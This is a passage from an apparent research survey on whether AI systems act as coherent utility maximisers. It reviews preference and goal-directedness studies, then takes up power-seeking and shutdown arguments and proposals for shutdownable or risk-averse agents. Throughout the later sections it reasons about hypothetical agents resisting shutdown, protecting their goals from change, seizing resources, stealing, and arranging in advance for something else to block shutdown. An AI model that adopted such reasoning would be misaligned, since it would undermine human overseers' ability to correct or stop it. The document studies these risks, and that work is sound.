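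The choices did show clear patterns. Models chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that called for the kind of essay they write when told to write whatever they like. Wang and colleagues point out that developers train models to be helpful, which includes doing tedious work, so training doesn't obviously explain these preferences. They couldn't test where the preferences came from because they didn't have access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

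This is better evidence about behaviour than a survey, because the model's answer determines what it does next. But Wang and colleagues fitted each experiment separately, so they didn't test whether one set of utilities could predict how a model would choose between, say, a short tedious task and a long report about real estate.

### Budgets and investments

Economists test whether an agent's choices are consistent by changing prices and seeing what it buys. In 2023 Chen and colleagues applied such tests to an early GPT model, and many similar studies have followed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others, and that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It also questions whether the economists' theory applies. The theory assumes a single agent that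 chooses under explicit budgets, but some tests of language models treat the prompt as the budget and the model's output as the purchase.

The usual score for the consistency of an agent's purchases is Afriat's index. It equals 1 when the purchases don't conflict, but *Revealed Rationality* notes that it can also equal 1 when they do. Suppose apples and oranges cost £1 each and a shopping program buys 4 apples and 2 oranges, although 2 apples and 4 oranges would also have cost £6. The next week oranges cost £2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges for £10, although its earlier basket would have cost £8. If it always wants more fruit, these purchases conflict. The index is based on how far budgets must be reduced before such conflicts disappear. Here even the smallest reduction is enough, because the program could then no longer have afforded the other basket in the first week, so the index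 is 1. A test should therefore also check directly for conflicts.

*Revealed Rationality* also recommends varying the setting between groups of questions, for example from groceries to pensions, but keeping the model in the same role within each group. Otherwise, a change of role may look like an inconsistency. This precaution is reasonable, but consistency within each role wouldn't show that one utility function covers all the roles.

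Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, study how models choose investments. For models whose internal workings can be inspected, they read off the numbers by which the model appears to rank its options. For models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimate the same numbers from repeated choices. They conclude that their findings broadly support treating language models as agents with stable, measurable preferences. Wang and colleagues report that all the models they tested were averse to risk, but to very different degrees.

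Buchanan and Foster also retrained an open model to have a chosen tolerance for risk, and its investments then closely matched that target. Developers can therefore produce something close to an expected-utility maximiser within a narrow area if they aim for one. The result is weaker evidence about whether training for general competence produces one unintentionally, or whether a model that is cautious with investments is equally cautious when it edits a database.

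*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, separates a model's beliefs from its values by eliciting its probabilities as well as its decisions. It then looks for the weights on different mistakes that best explain the decisions, given those probabilities. If a medical program gives a patient a 10% chance of infection and recommends treatment, it acts as if missing an infection were at least nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If it then declines to treat a similar patient with a 20% chance, no fixed weighting of the two mistakes explains both decisions. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as only moderate internal coherence. The method assumes that the model's stated probabilities guide its decisions, but a model might report one number and act on another.

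### Errors that vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers spread around that average. Suppose a delivery takes 60 minutes. A program that always predicts 70 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A program that predicts 50 half the time and 70 half the time has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second.

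The researchers tested models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability the model gave each answer. For programming problems, they recorded which automated tests the model's code passed.

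Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions may simply be harder, so the team also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but more of their error came from variance. The team didn't establish why. Long reasoning may introduce new mistakes, or a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

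Giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the share of error from variance. This is some evidence that more computing time makes a system more consistent on a fixed set of problems, as a defender of convergence would expect. Combining several attempts helped more. When the team averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but an agent can't combine attempts this way when it can't undo its actions.

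Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. As model size increased, the share of error from variance (inconsistent answers rather than consistently wrong ones) fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, they came closer to the right point on average, but the scatter around it shrank more slowly. The researchers infer that large models learn what to aim for faster than they learn to pursue it consistently over many steps. They conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

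Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has 60 units of error from bias and 40 from variance, and a larger one has 10 and 20. Variance has halved, but its share of the error has risen from 40% to 67%. Measured by losses, the larger model is closer to a maximiser with the right goal, even though its error-incoherence is higher.

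Variance also differs from violating the axioms. A program with cyclic preferences that always makes the same choices has no variance, yet a trader can reliably take its money. Conversely, an expected-utility maximiser that has no idea which of two answers is right may guess differently each time. Hägele and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the models give probabilities. But if a model always gives the right answer a probability of 50%, the formula counts all of its error as bias, even though the model is consistently ignorant rather than consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

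The researchers acknowledge the most important limit on their conclusion. Bias can come from a model falling short of its training objective, or from an objective that differs from what its developers intended. They think the objective was sound in all their tasks. They worry that if an objective were flawed, the second kind of bias would come to dominate, because the other errors shrink as models become more capable. The study therefore measures how models fail at tasks with a known right answer, and gives little evidence about how often models would acquire an unintended goal.

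Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that of all the ways a complicated system could behave, extremely few optimise a fixed objective, so such behaviour won't arise without considerable effort. That seems right for a system picked at random, but developers choose what to build, and the arguments from training and competition are about how much effort they will put into making it happen.

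### Pursuing a goal given in the prompt

A weak model may fail at a task it is doing its best to complete, and a strong one may succeed without much effort. To separate ability from effort, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

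Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm, but its tower is only 17 cm tall. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first gave each model a task that involved only measuring, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well during the larger task of building a tower. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building them while the simulation sometimes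 changed the model's moves or distracted it with passages from Wikipedia.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and none clearly reached it when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, although no block could be that tall. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the typical error.

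The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property. Encouraging the models improved their results but didn't close the gap. Telling them that the answer didn't matter made their results worse. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the simulation's replies. The study therefore doesn't cover them, although almost all the leading models now reason this way.

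A model with a low score may still be maximising something. Training may have taught it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and a maximiser that valued brevity would also stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues say that they test only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model has one utility function across tasks. A model could score 1 when asked to build the tallest tower and again when asked to build the shortest. Like the agents that Richens and colleagues describe, it would be good at pursuing whatever goal it was given.

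*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model agent did worse on harder tasks, but that changes to the environment made little difference when the task stayed equally difficult. The agent could also handle intermediate goals that it had to achieve first. However, it was affected by irrelevant features that resembled goals. This makes it harder to predict an agent's behaviour from the goal in its prompt, because the agent may pursue something else nearby.

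### From stated preferences to effort

After fitting utilities to their seven models, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether those utilities predicted how well the models worked. They asked each model to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Three other language models then compared the writing done for a high-ranked outcome with the writing done for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which.

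In 8,400 comparisons, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. A larger difference in utility didn't produce a larger difference in quality. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference either.

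A maximiser that was already doing its best would also do equally well for both outcomes, but the models were not doing their best. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of the time against work written without this encouragement. Another possibility is that they didn't believe in the sponsor. This is harder to rule out, although when the sponsor would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work for a competition with no stated outcome. Training to avoid harm might produce this response even in a model that treated the competition as fiction.

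Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences don't act as incentives. Their result covers only writing quality in one kind of competition, and they didn't test the most capable models available. They also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So a utility function fitted to survey answers may predict similar choices but be little help in predicting how hard a model works, or what it does when nobody asks it to compare two outcomes.

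*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that existing studies typically estimate preferences within one task, or elicit them without testing whether they explain behaviour in a strategically different setting. A stronger test would estimate a model's utilities in one setting and use them to predict its behaviour in several others. For example, researchers could estimate from a model's choices how much it values each of ten tasks, then give it an hour of computing time to divide among them. They could also offer it gambles over which task it will get, then restart it and offer the same gambles in different words. If one set of utilities predicted its behaviour throughout, that would be strong evidence that the model approximates a maximiser over those tasks. If each setting required different utilities, the model could be consistent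 within each setting without having a single utility function.

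## What the description implies about power, shutdown and goal change

A system could pass the strictest test of coherence and still be harmless. If one set of utilities predicted everything it did, we would know that its trade-offs were consistent, but not what it valued. It could value making paperclips, obeying people or doing very little, and still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

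Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom nevertheless expect agents with very different goals to behave alike in some ways. They argue that an agent with almost any goal will do better at achieving it if the agent keeps running, keeps its present goals and gathers resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Expected-utility theory describes how such an agent would choose between ways of pursuing its goals, but the conclusion that the agent is dangerous requires several more premises.

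### The missing premises

Take an agent that looks after a bridge. We would expect it to seek a great deal of power if roughly the following were true:

- Its utility depends on the state of the world. If it values only following the inspection manual, control of a steelworks is no use to it.
- It cares about a large part of the world. An agent that wants every bridge on Earth to be sound can use more resources than one that cares about a single bridge.
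- It cares about the distant future. Gaining power takes time, so it rarely helps an agent that cares only about whether the bridge is open tonight.
- Its gains don't level off. If a second crane is almost useless to it, it won't risk much for a thousand cranes.
- It has a real chance of success, and the attempt doesn't cost more than it is worth.

An agent may seek power without meeting all of these conditions. Suppose it cares only about one bridge, with a utility of 1 if the bridge lasts a century and 0 otherwise. The bridge has a 99.9% chance of lasting, and control of a steelworks would raise this to 99.95%. If taking over the steelworks had no downside, a maximiser would do it, however small the gain. But if the attempt had a 0.1% chance of provoking someone into wrecking the bridge, the bridge's chance of lasting would fall to 0.999 × 0.9995, or about 99.85%, and the agent would leave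 the steelworks alone. So a narrow goal keeps a maximiser from seeking power only if doing so has some downside.

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown on much weaker premises. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Even if the robot wants only to deliver one cup within ten minutes, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off until then. It needn't care about the rest of the world or what happens afterwards, provided it can prevent the shutdown easily enough. An agent has a reason to protect its goals only if it cares about what happens after they change and judges that by its current goals.

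### Power as a range of possible outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about a maximiser if we know nothing about what it values. He assumes expected-utility maximisation, although he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for it. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three outcomes. To represent our ignorance, he draws the agent's utility function at random. The draw is not biased towards any outcome, rules out no utility function in advance, and has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes.

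Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can still bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. For example, suppose one door leads to a room with tea, and another to a room with tea and coffee. Half of all random agents prefer coffee and take the second door. The other half can get tea through either door. If they choose by tossing a coin, half of them also take the second door, which brings the total to three-quarters of all agents.

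If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose the larger one, and may give something up or take a risk to get it. Money could extend the range in this way if it makes the agent a little better at whatever it attempts. Survival usually extends it too, if an agent that stays on can get the same results as shutdown by doing nothing.

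However, many positions can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts what agents choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other nine. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 11/12 from B. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/9 from A and 1/4 from B. Tarsney uses this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power predicts the more likely choice for every random agent.

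This matters less if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. His results predict much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent may want.

The results also don't imply that the agent will take power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that any one of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza at once. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems resemble a random draw, so the results describe a tendency that training might remove.

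### Wanting power and pursuing it

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an agent random desires, but asks whether it is more likely than chance to choose a particular act in a given decision. He finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later.

To see why the agent avoids chance, suppose it can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between them. The coin toss is never better than both A and B, so unless the agent is indifferent, it chooses A and B half the time each. If it picked at random, it would choose each option a third of the time.

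Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. In a one-off decision, if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. An agent that wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible would waste time making itself more intelligent first.

Gallow's result on survival seems to contradict Tarsney's because the two models treat survival differently. In Tarsney's model, an agent that survives can still bring about whatever would have happened without it, so it loses nothing by surviving. In Gallow's one-off decisions, the acts that keep the agent alive can also have consequences it dislikes. Which model fits better depends on whether a real system can stay on without giving up something it wants.

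Gallow also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he probably won't spend his life trying to make it. Some people reply that the pursuit would have smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about its desires. That seems right about downsides such as lost time or broken promises. But a more capable agent is also less likely to fail, which makes an attempt more attractive whatever the agent wants.

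Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* draws the same distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would seek so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

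Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and maximises a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. Roughly, they show that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that this doesn't establish the stronger claim. For instance, a robot that picks a corridor with three rooms over a corridor with one keeps its options open without threatening anybody.

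He also doubts that developers will build agents with goals bad enough to make them disempower people. An agent that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, but to disempower people it would have to care far too little about doing so, or want something else so much that it outweighed the harm. He notes that language models understand human morality quite well. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research.

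This is good evidence that the model could identify what people would find unacceptable, but weaker evidence about what it would do. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences between outcomes didn't predict how well the models performed when working towards those outcomes.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the view that AI systems may want power but not want it enough to destroy humanity. They compare such systems to a state that seeks power but cares somewhat about the welfare of people in other states.

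### The defenders' reply

A defender of the argument can accept these limits but reply that agents able to do useful long-range work will tend to meet the missing premises anyway. Companies want systems that can run a project for months with little supervision, so they have a reason to train agents that care about distant results. Results are also often easier to score than actions. Byrnes argues that agents that care about the distant future may also end up with more influence on it.

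Training may also produce a general drive to acquire resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, suggests this is likely because many training tasks require an agent to gather resources. A system that learns to secure money and computing time first in thousands of different tasks may come to do so even when a task doesn't need them.

The reply is persuasive about long horizons but less so about wide scope. A company that wants a hospital finished next year doesn't want an agent that cares about every hospital for the next thousand years. It could still get one, because an agent that wants hospitals in general may behave identically during training to one that wants only this hospital. Either agent could be perfectly coherent, so we can only find out which goal training produces by studying training.

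### When the gains level off

An agent is less inclined to gamble on seizing power if each extra unit of resources adds less to its utility than the last. Suppose an attempt to seize power has a 50% chance of giving the agent all the world's resources, and otherwise leaves it with none. Let x be its share of the resources. If its utility is x, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent will decline only if it can have at least half of the resources for certain. If its utility is √x, the attempt still has an expected utility of 0.5, but a guaranteed quarter is enough for it to decline, because √0.25 = 0.5.

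Both agents are perfect expected-utility maximisers. But a quarter of the world is still an enormous amount to give up for peace, and if the chance of success rises to 90%, the second agent would accept no less than 81% of the world.

*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training agents whose gains level off much sooner, and then paying them to cooperate. For an agent with wealth of w dollars, the essay suggests a utility function such as

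u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This never exceeds 1, however rich the agent becomes. Suppose the agent again has a 50% chance of seizing everything, and believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it if it cooperates. The attempt is worth almost exactly 0.5. An offer of $394 is worth

0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001

so the agent cooperates. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day. If it were 90% sure of being paid, $82 in all would be enough.

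An agent can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still have the seemingly foolish preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the whole universe. Because it satisfies the axioms, the threat of money pumps gives it no reason to change. Many other risk-averse agents would be more willing to take a gamble if they expected to face it many times, or if many copies of them faced it together. This agent wouldn't, because if it rejects each of several independent gambles, it also rejects the whole set.

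The proposal doesn't work if the agent is more confident of seizing power than of being paid. If it has a 95% chance of seizing power and a 90% chance of being paid, no offer is large enough. The essay therefore focuses mainly on AIs that are powerful but not nearly certain of success, and suggests paying them to reveal their own misalignment or to do safety research.

An agent can also be too cautious. If we replace 0.01 in the formula with 1, the agent would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. If an agent is also this cautious about human welfare, it might disobey a sensible instruction, or do something drastic, to avoid a tiny risk of a terrible future.

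The largest uncertainty is whether caution learned in training would hold at much higher stakes. Developers can train an agent on gambles for hundreds of dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which language models' caution carried over substantially but imperfectly from small stakes to astronomical ones. The choices at the largest stakes were presumably hypothetical, so the experiments don't show what a model would do with a real opportunity.

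### Valuing actions and bounded tasks

Developers could instead give an agent utilities over its own actions. Shah's construction, which makes any behaviour optimal for some utility function, is useless for prediction but can serve as a design. Suppose one purchasing program buys supplies as cheaply as it can and offers bribes in 2% of its purchases. We could train a second program to copy the first whenever the first program's action is legal, and otherwise to buy nothing. If actions that follow this rule have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the second program is a maximiser. It never offers a bribe, and it still makes the other 98% of the purchases on the same terms.

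An agent that adds up these utilities over its lifetime has a reason to keep running. It might break the rule once to prevent a shutdown, so that it can follow the rule a thousand more times. To avoid this, we could have it consider only its current action. A training method called MONA takes a similar approach. It rewards an agent for its current step and for a supervisor's approval of that step, but not for what happens later.

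Another option is to limit the actions an agent considers. A chess program that can only submit legal moves may play far better than any human, but it never considers hacking into its opponent's computer. Customers have good reasons to want such limits even if an agent's values seem right, because its calculations could still be wrong.

These designs have drawbacks. The purchasing program needs two rounds of training, and the unrestricted version has to exist before anyone can copy it. That may be acceptable for a program about as capable as a human, but a much more capable one could do serious harm before the copying began. Actions are also harder to judge than results. A company sees its profits every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

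The difficulties grow as systems become more advanced. A supervisor may not be able to tell whether an agent is obeying a rule against deception. Companies racing to build the most powerful system may decide that the restrictions are too burdensome. AI systems that do most of the research on their successors may find designs that are harder to restrict. So although a useful maximiser with utilities over actions need not seek power, people may not keep building maximisers of this kind.

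### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley's proposal for shutdown in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) relies on preferential gaps. He wants developers to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, if it likes paperclips and will be shut down on Tuesday either way, it prefers making six to making five. But it has no preference between making five before a shutdown on Tuesday and making a million before a shutdown on Wednesday.

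If the agent were merely indifferent between a short life and a long one, adding one paperclip to the long life would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and adding one to the short life would give it a reason to seek shutdown. Theorems by Nate Soares and colleagues and by Thornley generalise this by showing that, under some modest conditions, an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two lives, improving either one gives it no reason to resist or seek shutdown.

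A real agent chooses between lotteries, because it can't be certain when shutdown will come. Thornley therefore extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has no preference between two lotteries that have no possible trajectory length in common. He also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. For example, a customer who is happy to let a wheel choose her ice cream flavour won't bribe the seller to make mint more likely.

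He proves from these assumptions that the agent never gives up anything it values to make one length of life more likely than another, a result he calls Neutrality. More exactly, when two options leave the same lengths possible, the agent chooses one over the other if it is at least as good given every length and better given at least one.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips:

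| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, no paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |

Resisting shutdown loses the agent one paperclip but makes a long life much more likely. An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options within each column, and it allows shutdown because that yields one more paperclip in both. Thornley argues that almost every choice about shutdown has this form, because resistance uses time, energy or money that the agent could have used for its goals.

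Under some further conditions, he proves that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores its effect on how long it lives. It adds up each option's expected utility given each possible lifespan, and picks the option with the highest total. It behaves like someone who is certain that nothing she does will affect when she dies, and who may therefore still save for the future but won't pay for protection against death.

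To train such an agent, developers would give it less reward if it kept choosing to run for the same length of time, without letting it see or remember its earlier choices. Thornley and his co-authors found that this worked for simple reinforcement-learning agents, but larger systems would be a much harder test.

An agent like this can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its owner $1 honestly or steal $2. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, and if shutdown comes late, its owner gets another $100. Honest work has an expected value of $100 and theft only $3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because theft brings in a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that the agent would at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing, but this is reassuring only if the damage can be undone.

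Another objection is that surviving a shutdown attempt may be evidence of power. Suppose that in the paperclip example, an agent that resisted and survived would conclude that it was powerful enough to make ten paperclips instead of two. Neutrality then doesn't determine whether to resist, because the agent would expect more paperclips from resisting, given a late shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort to resist. He also expects evidence that people are willing to leave the agent running to matter more than evidence of its power.

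Neutral agents also violate Independence. Suppose an agent faces a coin toss. If it lands heads, the agent will make $2 and shut down late. If it lands tails, the agent has an 80% chance of making $2 and shutting down early, and a 20% chance of making $5 and shutting down late. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails, which would swap those two probabilities.

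An early shutdown still means $2, but the expected amount given a late shutdown rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more of the late shutdowns now follow tails. If a dollar counts the same however long the agent lives, the agent will pay up to about 40 cents for the robot. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent would pay nothing for the same protection.

An agent that never resists shutdown directly might still arrange in advance for something else to resist. Thornley thinks such arrangements will usually take too many resources, and that people can watch for them. He also accepts that money pumps for Independence might give the agent a reason to change its preferences, but expects that doing so would be difficult, take a lot of resources and be fairly easy to notice. For the gaps themselves, he again argues that the agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and keeping to it.

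### When a maximiser would change its goals

Suppose an agent now has utility function U and someone offers to replace it with U′. If it judges the future by U, it accepts when

E(U, if it changes to U′) > E(U, if it keeps U)

An agent that maximises U will usually refuse to have its goal changed, because outcomes usually score higher on U if it keeps pursuing U. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow identifies supports this part of Bostrom's argument, even for agents with random desires. But the agent uses U to compare keeping its goal with changing it, and keeping it doesn't always score higher.

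Suppose an agent wants only paperclips. If it keeps this goal, there is a 90% chance that its owners will close its factory and a 10% chance that it will make 100 paperclips. If it agrees to want staples instead, they will keep the factory open and it will make 20 paperclips as a by-product. It expects only 10 paperclips if it refuses, so it accepts. An agent that cares only about a job that finishes before the change will also accept, provided someone gives it a small reward that it values now.

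Gallow gives a stranger case with two buttons. An agent wants only to press the left button as often as possible, but pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes it want only to press the left. To preserve its goal, the agent would have to avoid the left button, so it would never do what it wants. If it lets its goal change, it alternates between the buttons and presses the left one half the time.

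*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects more generally that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to a goal it has. Once the goal is gone, the agent no longer needs the means to achieve it.

One reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, as humans roughly do. Let V₀ be the agent's values now, Vₜ its values at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. The reply concerns an agent that maximises the expected value of

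V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

Such an agent will normally protect its values, because each term depends on V₀. The objection and the reply can both be right. An agent whose goals drift may not be making a mistake, but an agent that ranks whole futures by V₀ has a reason to prevent any drift that it foresees.

We could instead design an agent to maximise

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

where it judges each moment by the values it will have then. This agent wouldn't defend its present values, but it might look for new ones that are easier to satisfy. If it could make itself value empty factories, it could score highly without making any paperclips. Its developers would have to stop it from changing its own goals, or make sure that it took no account of how its actions would affect them.
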